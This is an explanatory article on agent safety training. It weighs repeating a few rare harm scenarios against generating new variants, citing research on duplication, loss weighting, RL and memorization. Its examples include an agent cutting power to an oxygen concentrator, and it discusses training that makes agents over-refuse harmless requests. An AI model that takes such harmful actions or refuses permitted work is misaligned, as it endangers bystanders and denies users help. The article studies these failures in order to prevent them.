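# Repeating rare harm scenarios or generating new ones in agent safety training

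## What is the choice when a harm category has only a few examples?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email client or a thermostat control. Given a request, it calls a tool, reads the result, and picks the next call, often for many steps in a row. Agent safety training teaches the model to do this without causing harm. Developers put the model in situations where something can go wrong, compare what it does with what they want, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to close the gap. They sort these situations by type of harm, such as lost money, leaked private data, or bodily injury, and some types tend to have far more examples than others. A developer may have thousands of situations about leaked data but only a few dozen about injury. To give injury more weight in training, the developer can show the model the same few dozen many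 times or create new ones.

Chatbots have the same problem, but an agent's mistakes are actions. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. They point out that such an agent changes files, websites and accounts directly, sometimes irreversibly.

### Scenarios, trajectories and two ways to train

A *scenario* is a task, with its tools and setting, designed to expose the agent to a risk. In *JANUS* (2026), a project that simulates risky agent behaviour without running real tools, a scenario contains the user's instruction, descriptions of the available tools, a criterion for evaluating the run and, if the danger comes from the setting, a plan for placing it there.

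In one invented scenario, a user tells the agent that runs their house, "I'm away for a week, please get the electricity use down as far as you can." The agent can list devices, read their power history and switch smart plugs on and off. One plug, labelled only "guest room 2", powers an oxygen concentrator for a visiting relative, and the device notes mention this. An agent that switches off every plug follows the request literally and may kill the relative. A good agent reads the notes, leaves that plug on, switches off the rest and reports what it did.

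A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including every message, tool call and result. *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) treats a trajectory as a list of steps, each an action paired with the observation that follows it, and counts the whole trajectory as unsafe if any step is unsafe. So an agent that shuts off the concentrator and restores it ten minutes later has still failed, even though the house ends up in the right state. Kang and colleagues check for hazards after every step for the same reason.

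Developers then train on scenarios in one of two ways, or both in turn. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they supply a trajectory that shows good behaviour, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text in the agent's turns. It does this by minimising the *loss*, the negative logarithm of those probabilities, which is large wherever the model assigns the right response a low probability. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

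Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical use of RL for agent safety in *RUBAS*. They had GPT-5.1 write 2,353 scenarios across 82 tool environments: 2,000 harmful, 235 ambiguous and 118 harmless. The model being trained made eight attempts at each. Mostly automatic checks graded its choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final answer and the helpfulness of the run, and the update favoured attempts that beat the others at the same scenario. After three passes through the data, the average risk score of an 8-billion-parameter model over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 39.1% for a version they trained with SFT. In a set this size, a harm category that makes up one per cent of the data has about two dozen scenarios.

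What the score should reward is a little subtle. Kang and colleagues write it as a product: a task-completion score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a safety score that is 1 if the agent triggered no forbidden event and 0 otherwise. In the oxygen scenario, cutting every plug earns zero because the safety score is zero. Refusing to touch anything also earns zero, because the bill stays where it was. Full marks require doing the job and avoiding the hazard. (In their actual RL stage Kang and colleagues trained on tasks that test capability, and left the safety lessons to the SFT stage before it.)

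Repeating a scenario in SFT shows the model the same text again, while repeating it in RL has the model make new attempts at the same situation.

Much of the relevant research trains a *guard model*, a separate model that reads an agent's trajectory and judges whether it is safe, rather than the agent itself. Guard models also need balanced data, and their developers have thought hard about how to get it. But their results only partly apply to agents, because a guard model has to recognise danger, while an agent must also find a safe way to finish the task.

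### Why some categories stay thin

A *harm category* is a named type of risk used to sort safety data. It is *thin* when it has too few scenarios to fill the share of training that the developer intends for it, so forty scenarios can be enough for a harm that the developer gives low priority.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) built a guard model on two existing collections of agent trajectories and found that several types of violation were rare or missing in them. This is roughly what one would expect, since developers have mostly used agents for code, documents and web pages. The Shanghai laboratory's later taxonomy, in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), defines physical harm to include unsafe control of real-world devices. It describes the forms privacy harm takes in two current agent systems, OpenClaw and Codex, but leaves both entries for physical harm blank.

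Even test collections have few examples involving smart-home devices. ToolEmu, an early test bed covered in the survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), uses a language model to simulate the tools. It has 144 test cases for 36 high-stakes toolkits, including smart-home devices, or an average of four cases per toolkit. The survey also notes that evaluations generally look for harm to the user giving the instructions and miss harm to people who never deal with the agent, such as a relative staying in the guest room.

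Other harms are hard to stage. Collecting real trajectories of an agent endangering a household would be dangerous, and even for milder failures the Shanghai laboratory describes real recordings as costly to gather, hard to scale and limited by privacy and safety concerns. Simulation helps, but simulating physical danger convincingly takes work. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing agents, combines a robot body, networked sensors and controls, time that advances with every action, and hazards that develop on their own while the agent is busy elsewhere. None of the earlier benchmarks it surveys has all of these features.

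In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) had far fewer examples of failures than of ordinary commands. For ordinary commands, they could draw on HomeBench, a benchmark with 175,000 smart-home test cases. For failures such as power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 cases and checked each by hand. The 50 cases cover ten categories, with about five in each.

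Finally, developers leave fewer examples in each category when they use finer labels. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tests the physical safety of language models that direct robots, and it labels each scenario by who or what gets harmed and by the type of hazard. Among the scenarios with a malicious instruction, 229 involve breaking or dropping property, while some pairs of labels have only one or two scenarios. Electric shock appears 135 times, with property as the target in 114 scenarios, the robot itself in 14 and a person in 7. A single electric shock category would therefore look well covered, even though it has few examples of harm to a person, which matters most.

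Agent taxonomies multiply labels much faster. *AgentDoG* sorts each unsafe trajectory by where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. In January 2026 it had 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, or 1,120 possible combinations. *AgentDoG 1.5*, in May, raised the numbers to 15, 21 and 11, or 3,465 combinations. The laboratory's final training set for its guard model has roughly 1,000 examples, so it could cover at most about 29% of the combinations, even if every example had a different one. The same project's SFT data for the agent itself has 28,705 safety trajectories, which is still only about eight per combination if spread evenly.

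The figure of 3,465 combinations somewhat overstates the problem, because some combinations make little sense and no developer needs data for them. One example is a risk source specific to coding agents paired with a failure specific to a messaging assistant. If 1,000 examples were sorted by harm alone, each of the 11 types would have about 90 on average. A developer who finds very few examples in a category should first ask whether the label is too narrow. Merging labels is easy, but it adds no information. A dataset with seven scenarios about a person receiving a shock still has only seven after the merger.

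### What the developer has to decide

A hypothetical developer has a pool of 10,000 scenarios, 40 of which concern physical harm through connected devices. Without any adjustment, each scenario has equal weight in the average loss, so the device category has 0.4% of the total weight. If training updates the model on batches of 32 scenarios, one pass through the pool takes 313 updates, and at least 273 of them contain no device scenario. The model has to retain what it learns from the other 40 or fewer through many updates on other kinds of scenarios.

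The Shanghai laboratory warns that a few frequent patterns in raw data would dominate training and weaken a guard model's judgment of rare risks. *DT-Guard* (2026), a classifier for unsafe text, uses training data sampled by category across nine risk types for the same reason. Gu and colleagues found the same problem within single trajectories, where routine steps far outnumber the steps at which a monitor should intervene, so the routine steps would have taken most of the training weight.

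*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that where safety training offers little guidance, a model tends to fall back on habits from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns from a huge body of general text. Even so, 40 scenarios in 10,000 may be enough, because a model may learn from scenarios about servers or bank transfers to check before an irreversible step, and apply the lesson to a smart plug. But the developer would be relying on the model to generalize, with very little training aimed at the harm itself.

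Suppose the developer wants 400 draws from the device category in each pass, where a *draw* is one showing of one scenario. The other 9,960 scenarios are still shown once each, so a pass grows to 10,360 draws, and about 3.9% of them come from the device category.

One way to reach a 3.9% share is *duplication*, in which the developer shows each of the 40 scenarios, unchanged, ten times per pass. Another is *loss weighting*, in which the developer shows each scenario once and multiplies its loss by ten. This gives the category the same share of the weighted average without lengthening the pass. Gu and colleagues used weights to balance routine steps against steps that call for intervention, assigning half of the total weight to each group.

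Alternatively, a developer can treat the 40 originals as *seed scenarios* and generate 360 *variants* from them. A variant carries the same risk as its seed in different circumstances. For example, a developer might turn the oxygen scenario into one where the plug powers a refrigerator full of insulin, or one where a landlord's agent shuts down the heating in a flat it wrongly assumes is empty. Each of the 400 scenarios then appears once per pass.

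The developer can also mix the two, for example by generating 160 variants and showing all 200 scenarios twice.

| Option | Distinct device scenarios | Showings of each per pass | Device draws per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 1 | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Duplication | 40 | 10 | 400 of 10,360 (3.9%) |
| Variants | 400 | 1 | 400 of 10,360 (3.9%) |
| Mixture | 200 | 2 | 400 of 10,360 (3.9%) |

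The last three rows give the category the same weight and number of updates, so any difference in the trained agent has to come from the content of the 400 draws. With duplication, the developer knows all of the material and can check the 40 scenarios by hand. But over three passes, the number Loye and colleagues used, an SFT model would see each trajectory thirty times, and by the end it may have little left to learn except the wording. With variants, the model sees ten times as many situations, provided that they are really different, the danger in each is real, and the behaviour presented as safe is in fact safe. A generator that rewrites the oxygen concentrator scenario 360 times under different names would only produce more expensive duplication. The choice depends on how much an agent still gains from seeing a known scenario again, compared with seeing a new one of uncertain quality.

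## What does repeating a scenario do in training, and when does it help?

When each training step is small, duplicating a scenario has nearly the same effect as increasing its loss weight, so most findings about one method apply to the other. The effects differ in a few cases, and they differ more in RL than in SFT.

### Ten showings or ten times the weight

Take the developer with 40 device scenarios in a pool of 10,000. Let D be the summed loss over the device scenarios and O the summed loss over the other 9,960. If each device scenario appears ten times per pass, training minimises the average

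(O + 10D) / 10,360.

If every scenario appears once and the developer multiplies the device losses by ten, training minimises

(O + 10D) / 10,000.

The expressions differ by a constant factor of 1.036, which a slightly different learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) cancels out. The gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter, is also a sum over scenarios, so its expected value matches up to the same factor. Showing a scenario k times is therefore equivalent in expectation to giving it weight k.

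But each update uses only one batch, and at that level the methods differ considerably. With loss weighting, at most 40 of the 313 updates in a pass include a device scenario, and when a batch of 32 contains one, that scenario carries about a quarter of the weight (10 parts in 41). With duplication, roughly 72% of the 324 updates include at least one device scenario, at ordinary weight.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared the gradient noise from changing how often a group appears in the data with the noise from changing its weight. Let a be the share of the loss that the group should have, and f its actual share of the data. The group's contribution to the noise scales with a if the developer changes how often it appears, and with a²/f if the developer changes its weight. For the device category,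 a is 0.0386 and f is 0.004, which gives 0.039 for duplication and 0.373 for weighting, nearly ten times as much.

They also built a toy case in which the noise does damage. The loss curve has two valleys, and the deeper one belongs to a group that should count for 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the data. When weights corrected for this imbalance, training that began near the bottom of the deeper valley jumped to the shallower one within a few steps. With resampling, it stayed in the deeper valley. The toy case has one parameter and a language model has billions, so I would not use it to estimate how often weighting fails in practice. But An and colleagues also found that resampling did better in experiments on regression, classification and a prediction task from RL.

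Duplicating a scenario also differs from giving it a larger weight because the gradient is recomputed between showings. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − 1)² for a single parameter θ that starts at 0, so the target is 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, ten separate steps bring θ to 0.97, while one step at ten times the weight sends it to 3, further from the target than it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, the results are 0.096 and 0.1, so the choice hardly matters. Fine-tuning mostly uses small learning rates, so a moderate weight usually doesn't overshoot. Many training recipes also cap the size of each gradient, which can remove part of a large weight's effect.

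Copies that land in the same batch lose this advantage. In SFT, two copies of a trajectory in one batch have identical gradients, so they act like one trajectory with double weight. With 40 scenarios copied ten times each and shuffled into batches of 32, this happens about five times per pass. With four scenarios copied a hundred times each, it happens about sixty times.

### The same text in SFT, new attempts in RL

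In SFT, repeating a scenario means training on the same text again. Training raises the model's score for each token (a word or piece of a word) by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. The increase is half its maximum at p = 0.5 and a hundredth of its maximum at p = 0.99. Each repetition therefore tends to teach the model less than the one before, and giving a trajectory ten times the weight has little effect if the model can already recite it.

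In RL, each showing brings new attempts. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others at the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the agent attempts the oxygen scenario eight times, reading the device notes in seven attempts and cutting the plug in one. With rewards of 1 and 0, each good attempt gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the bad one about −2.6, so training pushes hard against the failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the reward from a repeated scenario teaches the agent something only while its results on that scenario still vary.

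Duplication and weighting therefore differ more in RL than in SFT. Suppose an agent cuts the plug in 2% of its attempts, and each copy of the scenario gets eight attempts. One copy has a 15% chance of producing at least one failure, and ten copies have an 80% chance. Multiplying the loss by ten adds no attempts, and if all eight went well, the loss being multiplied is zero. A developer doing RL should prefer copies to weights for rare failures, which are much of what safety training is for, although ten copies require ten times as many runs of the scenario.

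### What older work on rare classes found

People who built classifiers for fraud or rare diseases had to choose between repeating rare examples and generating new ones long before language models. In 2002 Chawla and colleagues introduced SMOTE, partly because copying rare examples led decision trees to draw tight boundaries around the copies. SMOTE creates artificial examples at points between a rare example and its nearest neighbours, much as one might generate variants of a scenario. But when Buda, Maki and Mazurowski compared remedies for rare classes in neural network image classifiers in 2018, plain oversampling, which repeats the rare examples, worked best in almost every case and did not cause overfitting.

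Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, then tested whether weights still matter once a network has fitted its training data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images were classified as dogs, but most of that effect had gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights then gave the same label to 82% of test images, about the same as networks that shared a weight and differed only in their random starting point (78%). The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

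The theory behind their experiment is that once a simple linear classifier separates all its training examples, further training moves its boundary towards the position with the widest gap on either side. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, and a copy lies in the same place as the original. With enough training, copying an example therefore has no more effect than giving it more weight. A new example can move the boundary if it lies in a different place.

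*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of how the importance weights' influence fades. Byrd and Lipton had found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of that influence, but *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of this effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. A developer who sets a weight of ten therefore cannot assume that the finished model will reflect that factor.

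Agent training usually stops long before the model fits the whole pool. After three passes, most trajectories are only partly learned, and in this early phase weighting or duplicating trajectories has its full effect. But the model learns the duplicated device trajectories faster and may finish learning them well before the other 9,960, after which the extra copies add little.

### Repeating a small set of reasoning examples

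This suggests that repetition gives diminishing returns. However, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found a setting where it beats new data by a wide margin. The study fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, three open models with 7, 8 and 4 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The training examples were long worked answers to questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

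They held the *update budget*, the total number of training steps, at up to 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples and the number of passes over them. One run saw 51,200 examples once, another saw 25,600 twice, and so on down to 400 examples shown 128 times. Each run started from the pretrained model. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass over 51,200 examples, which if anything favours new data. They tested the models on two years of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

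The table shows average accuracy over the three tests, in per cent. The figure in brackets is token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that match the model's top guess.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8) | 18.9 (79.4) | 16.2 (81.5) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
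| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 (100) | 34.4 (100) | 18.7 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

For Olmo3-7B, training for 128 passes over 400 examples scored 12 to 26 points higher than one pass over 51,200 examples, depending on the test. Accuracy rises with the number of passes until the model can reproduce its training answers almost perfectly. After that, the larger Olmo model holds steady, while the smallest model gets worse. Qwen3-4B peaks at 8 passes and loses more than half of that score by 128 passes, but it still does better than after one pass.

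Much of the gain from repetition comes from learning to finish answers. Each test answer had a limit of 30,000 tokens, and an answer still unfinished at the limit scored nothing. Kopiczko and colleagues found that after one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its GPQA answers and got 13% right overall. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 99% and got 40% right. Among finished answers, accuracy was 43% after the single pass and 41% after 16 passes. The single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, so 43% probably overstates its ability, but there is little sign here that repetition taught the model more science. It seems to have taught the model to finish long chains of reasoning, which the single-pass model failed to learn from 16 times as many examples.

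Agents also have habits of this kind, such as reading the device notes before switching anything off or reporting what they did at the end. Such a habit can appear in every good trajectory in a category, and showing the agent 40 trajectories ten times each may well be enough to teach it. The same repetition may not be enough to teach the agent that an unlabelled plug might power medical equipment, because it must recognise that danger in homes that none of the 40 scenarios describe.

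Kopiczko and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the training answers. When the strong Qwen3-8B wrote them, the best share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved in at least one of several tries rose from 55.0% at 6,400 updates to 66.6% at 25,600. When the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote them, the best share fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. Repetition beat new data with either teacher, but a larger training budget, which also brought more examples, helped only when the examples were good. This result is relevant to a developer who has a weak model write 360 device trajectories.

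One of their results almost certainly does not carry over to agent safety training. Training on worked answers that reached the wrong result did about as well as training on correct ones, and on GPQA it did better (29.3% against 23.4% after 16 passes). Presumably a wrong mathematical answer still shows the form of careful reasoning. A device trajectory that ends with the concentrator switched off demonstrates the act the developer wants to prevent, so repeating it in training would reinforce that act.

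### One problem, copied to fill the batch

The most extreme case of repetition comes from RL. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled a batch of 128 with copies of a single mathematics problem. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, wrote eight answers to each copy, making 1,024 attempts at the problem at every step. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

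Training on one repeated problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 different problems, including the repeated one, also gave 73.6%. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

The problem need not be hard. In one that worked well, the model had to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and before training it could already do everything except the last step, a cube root. Wang and colleagues found that training on the cube root alone still raised the average over the six tests to 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. They tried 14 problems one at a time, and nearly all raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The two clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key and one the model almost never solved, and in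 both cases the attempts rarely earned a reward.

Training accuracy on the single problem neared 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising for well over a thousand more. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the *entropy loss*, a term in the training objective that rewards varied output. Because of it, the model still occasionally gets the problem wrong, and GRPO gives these rare wrong attempts a large negative advantage. Late in training, the model's answers to the repeated problem became multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

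As with Kopiczko and colleagues, a good part of the gain has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of responses trailed off into repeated text. Wang and colleagues ran the same training with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. This raised MATH500 accuracy to about 65%, which was roughly four-fifths of the full improvement. Training with entropy loss and no reward reached 63.4% after 20 steps, before the output became random, and they suspect that this gain also came from better formatting. Rewarding correct answers still added about seven points on MATH500, so training on one problem did more than improve formatting.

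The advantage of training on a single problem is smaller for models without specialised mathematical training. The table gives Wang and colleagues' average scores over the six tests.

| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
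| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model, got about two-thirds of the possible gain from training on one problem and nearly all of it from training on sixteen. Those sixteen were chosen because the model's success rate on them had varied most during an earlier training run. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on sixteen random problems did no better than training on one. If agents behave similarly, a developer with 40 device scenarios would do well to repeat those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

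A training problem's topic poorly predicted where the model improved. Training on one number theory problem raised number theory scores less than training on a precalculus problem did. Repeating a device scenario might therefore make an agent more careful in general without helping much with devices in particular. Wang and colleagues also changed the answer key of the wind problem. MATH500 accuracy was 57.0% with the wrong answer 4, which the model could reach, compared with 64.4% with a wrong answer it could never reach and 74.8% with the original key. The scoring rule in a safety scenario serves as the answer key, so if it rewards an agent for refusing to touch any plug, repetition will efficiently teach the agent to refuse.

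### From mathematics to safe behaviour

Both studies elicit mathematics and science abilities that the model largely already has. Neither repeats a small category inside a large mixture, and neither measures harm or over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

Refusal in chat models seems to be a skill of the same sort. Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests, but a few safety examples can reverse this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports a similar recovery from a single example, and it made little difference which model had written it. So a handful of examples can restore refusal in a model that has learned it and lost it, and variety adds little. But an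 agent that has never learned to check what a plug powers has no earlier habit for those examples to restore.

Repeating safety text added little in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). The researchers ended the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models with text about harmful requests, including unsafe drafts and critiques of them. They then measured how much refusal the models lost in a later stage of training that taught them to favour the better of two answers. They repeated their 219 million tokens of safety text 2.3 times to reach the planned 500 million, and also ran a version with a single pass. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the models lost 35.7 points of refusal with repetition and 35.3 without, against 51.2 for models given ordinary web text. On AdvBench, they lost 7.2 points with repetition and 7.9 without, against 11.8 with web text. These results may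 not apply to a category with few examples, where a single pass leaves far more to learn.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) come closest to testing the developer's actual problem. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model for Brazilian Portuguese by SFT on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions. In the first of three rounds, they wrote 1,539 refusals from 465 harmful seed requests but kept only 200 general examples, so refusals made up about 82% of the mixture. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. With 1,700 general examples, refusals of harmless requests fell to 23.5%.

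The model still refused some harmless requests, such as a question about helping a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues therefore oversampled good answers to crisis requests and enlarged the helpful set from 145 examples to 280. Over-refusal fell to 11.8%, and the model refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests, up from 14. Results improved after they repeated a small group of examples within a larger mixture, but the drop in over-refusal amounts to four test items in one training run. No run separates the effect of the copies from that of the other changes.

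Menezes and colleagues also varied only the general share of the mixture, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% at a share of 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. These figures come from the same 34 requests, so the rise may be chance, but the fall before it is large. A device category with 3.9% of the draws is far below the 82% that caused trouble in their first round. The developer's risk is over-refusal within that category. If most of the pool's smart-home scenarios are dangerous, repeating them ten times could make the agent reluctant to switch off an ordinary lamp.

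The usual protection against over-refusal is a *benign counterpart*, a harmless scenario that looks like a harmful one. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on harmful prompts alone with training on an equal mix of those prompts and harmless ones written in the style of attacks. With harmful prompts alone, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 74–84% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. With the mixture it refused 30–51%, but attacks succeeded somewhat more often (5.1% against 2.1% in one comparison). A developer who duplicates harmful scenarios should also duplicate their benign counterparts, so that the harmful scenarios aren't the only ones given extra weight.

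Giving more weight to a narrow set of safety examples can make a model less safe. In *DataRx* (2026), which mixes safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics, a few examples from a high-quality safety dataset sharply cut the success rate of attacks, but raising their share further sometimes pushed the rate back up. *DataRx* tentatively suggests that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the model overfitted to them. If that is right, giving 40 device scenarios the weight of 400 could carry the same risk.

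The spacing between repeats may also matter. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of only 100 million parameters on a fixed set of 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, repeated many times, with varying amounts of web text in between. Adding 6% web text gave far better results on MATH500 than repeating the mathematics alone. With more web text, the model could also use more repeats before its score began to fall. The score peaked after about 30 passes with the least web text and about 175 with equal amounts of web text and mathematics. They also found that the model forgot most of what it had retained about a particular text after 1 to 5 billion further tokens, and that repeating the text then helped the model as much as training on a new one.

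When a category with few scenarios sits inside a large pool, other scenarios separate its repeated copies, which provides some of this spacing. But the gaps are short. At 5,000 tokens per trajectory, a pass of 10,360 draws is about 52 million tokens, so ten evenly spread copies would be about 5 million tokens apart. If the model forgot at the same rate as that small model, it would see each copy long before it had forgotten the last one. A larger model fine-tuned at a lower learning rate may forget at a different rate, and Zuo and colleagues did not test one.

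## When does repetition turn into memorization?

A model trained on the same device trajectory 30 times may *memorize* it, meaning it can reproduce the training text but can't apply the lesson in a new form. An agent that has memorized the oxygen scenario will leave on the plug called "guest room 2" in that house, but may still cut the power to a dialysis machine in another.

### How to detect it

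Developers usually first notice memorization when the loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on similar, unseen text falls and then rises. A more direct test is to give the model the beginning of a training text and see whether it writes the rest word for word. For an agent, the most important test is to ask for the same content in another form, because a model can recite a text perfectly and still be unable to do this.

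Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, ran all of these tests on text that no model could have seen. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented events and mixed them into ordinary web text at 5% of each batch, close to the device category's 3.9%. For the first few hundred steps (fewer than five passes through the documents), the loss on unseen documents fell along with the training loss. Then the loss on unseen documents rose, and word-for-word recall of the training documents increased.

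With fiction fixed at 5% of each batch, smaller sets repeated more often. The smallest set, about 66 outlines listing the people, places and facts of each event, was memorized almost at once and helped the models least with questions about the events. The outlines were also more uniform in style than the documents, so either the set's small size or its uniformity could explain the result. When fiction filled half or all of each batch, the models began reciting it with no useful period beforehand.

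The recitation test can mistake common endings for memorized ones, because a model would write some endings anyway. The strict check is *counterfactual memorization*, which compares a model trained with a text to one trained without it, but this takes a new training run for every text. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a check that needs less computation. They compare the probability a model gives an ending after its own beginning with the average probability it gives that ending after other beginnings from the training data. If the two are similar, the ending is common rather than memorized. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual definition counts as memorized were merely common.

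Agent trajectories are full of such text, including tool-call syntax, device lists in a standard format and stock closing reports. A developer who runs the recitation test should therefore score only the parts specific to one scenario, such as the sentence that mentions the concentrator.

### What thirty showings can do

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for three passes, the same number as in the running example. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data, with 1 to 50 copies of each. Then they gave the models the text before an address or number and checked whether they produced the right one. In one experiment with Gemma-2-2B, they tested the same 50 items at each number of copies.

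| Copies in the data | Showings over three passes | Items the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 150 | 98% |

Thirty showings were enough for this model, but the threshold varies a lot between models. In the main experiment, LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 64.4% of the items after ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none after ten and 7.7% after twenty. The loss only weakly predicted which items a model would reproduce. Given one reproduced item and one that wasn't, the loss ranked them correctly about 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A developer who wants to know whether a model can recite a seed should therefore test this directly by prompting the model to recite it.

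Noor and colleagues also tried capping the gradient of each example. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, this cut recall at ten copies to nearly zero, but at fifty copies the model still reproduced everything. For Gemma-3-1B, capping raised recall at fifty copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

These percentages don't transfer directly to trajectories, because a phone number is short and arbitrary, while a trajectory may run to thousands of tokens, most of them fairly predictable. Recitation is a safety failure in itself only if the seeds come from real households and contain private details. The important question is whether a model that can recite a safe trajectory can also act on its lesson.

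### Reciting a text without being able to use it

The best-known experiment on this question concerns facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

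With one fixed biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, although it could predict the facts inside the biographies with over 99% accuracy. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. Both models trained for 80,000 steps and saw each person about 540 times. A larger model that saw each fixed biography 1,350 times also failed. Changing only the wording across the five biographies gave 41%, and changing only the sentence order gave 70%.

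To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With fixed biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, which a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply. With five varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly soon after the person's name.

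A repeated trajectory could go wrong in the same way. The agent always sees the same device list and makes the same calls in the same order before it decides to leave "guest room 2" on, so the model may learn to base the decision on that sequence instead of on the note about oxygen.

However, repetition did better in the same study when Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies and questions together from the start. The model reached 86.6% with one fixed biography per person, and 77.7% with more natural biographies written by Llama. Agent SFT is closer to this joint training than to reading first and answering questions later, because a trajectory already shows the model using the information. The 9.7% figure therefore probably overstates how much a developer would lose by repeating trajectories.

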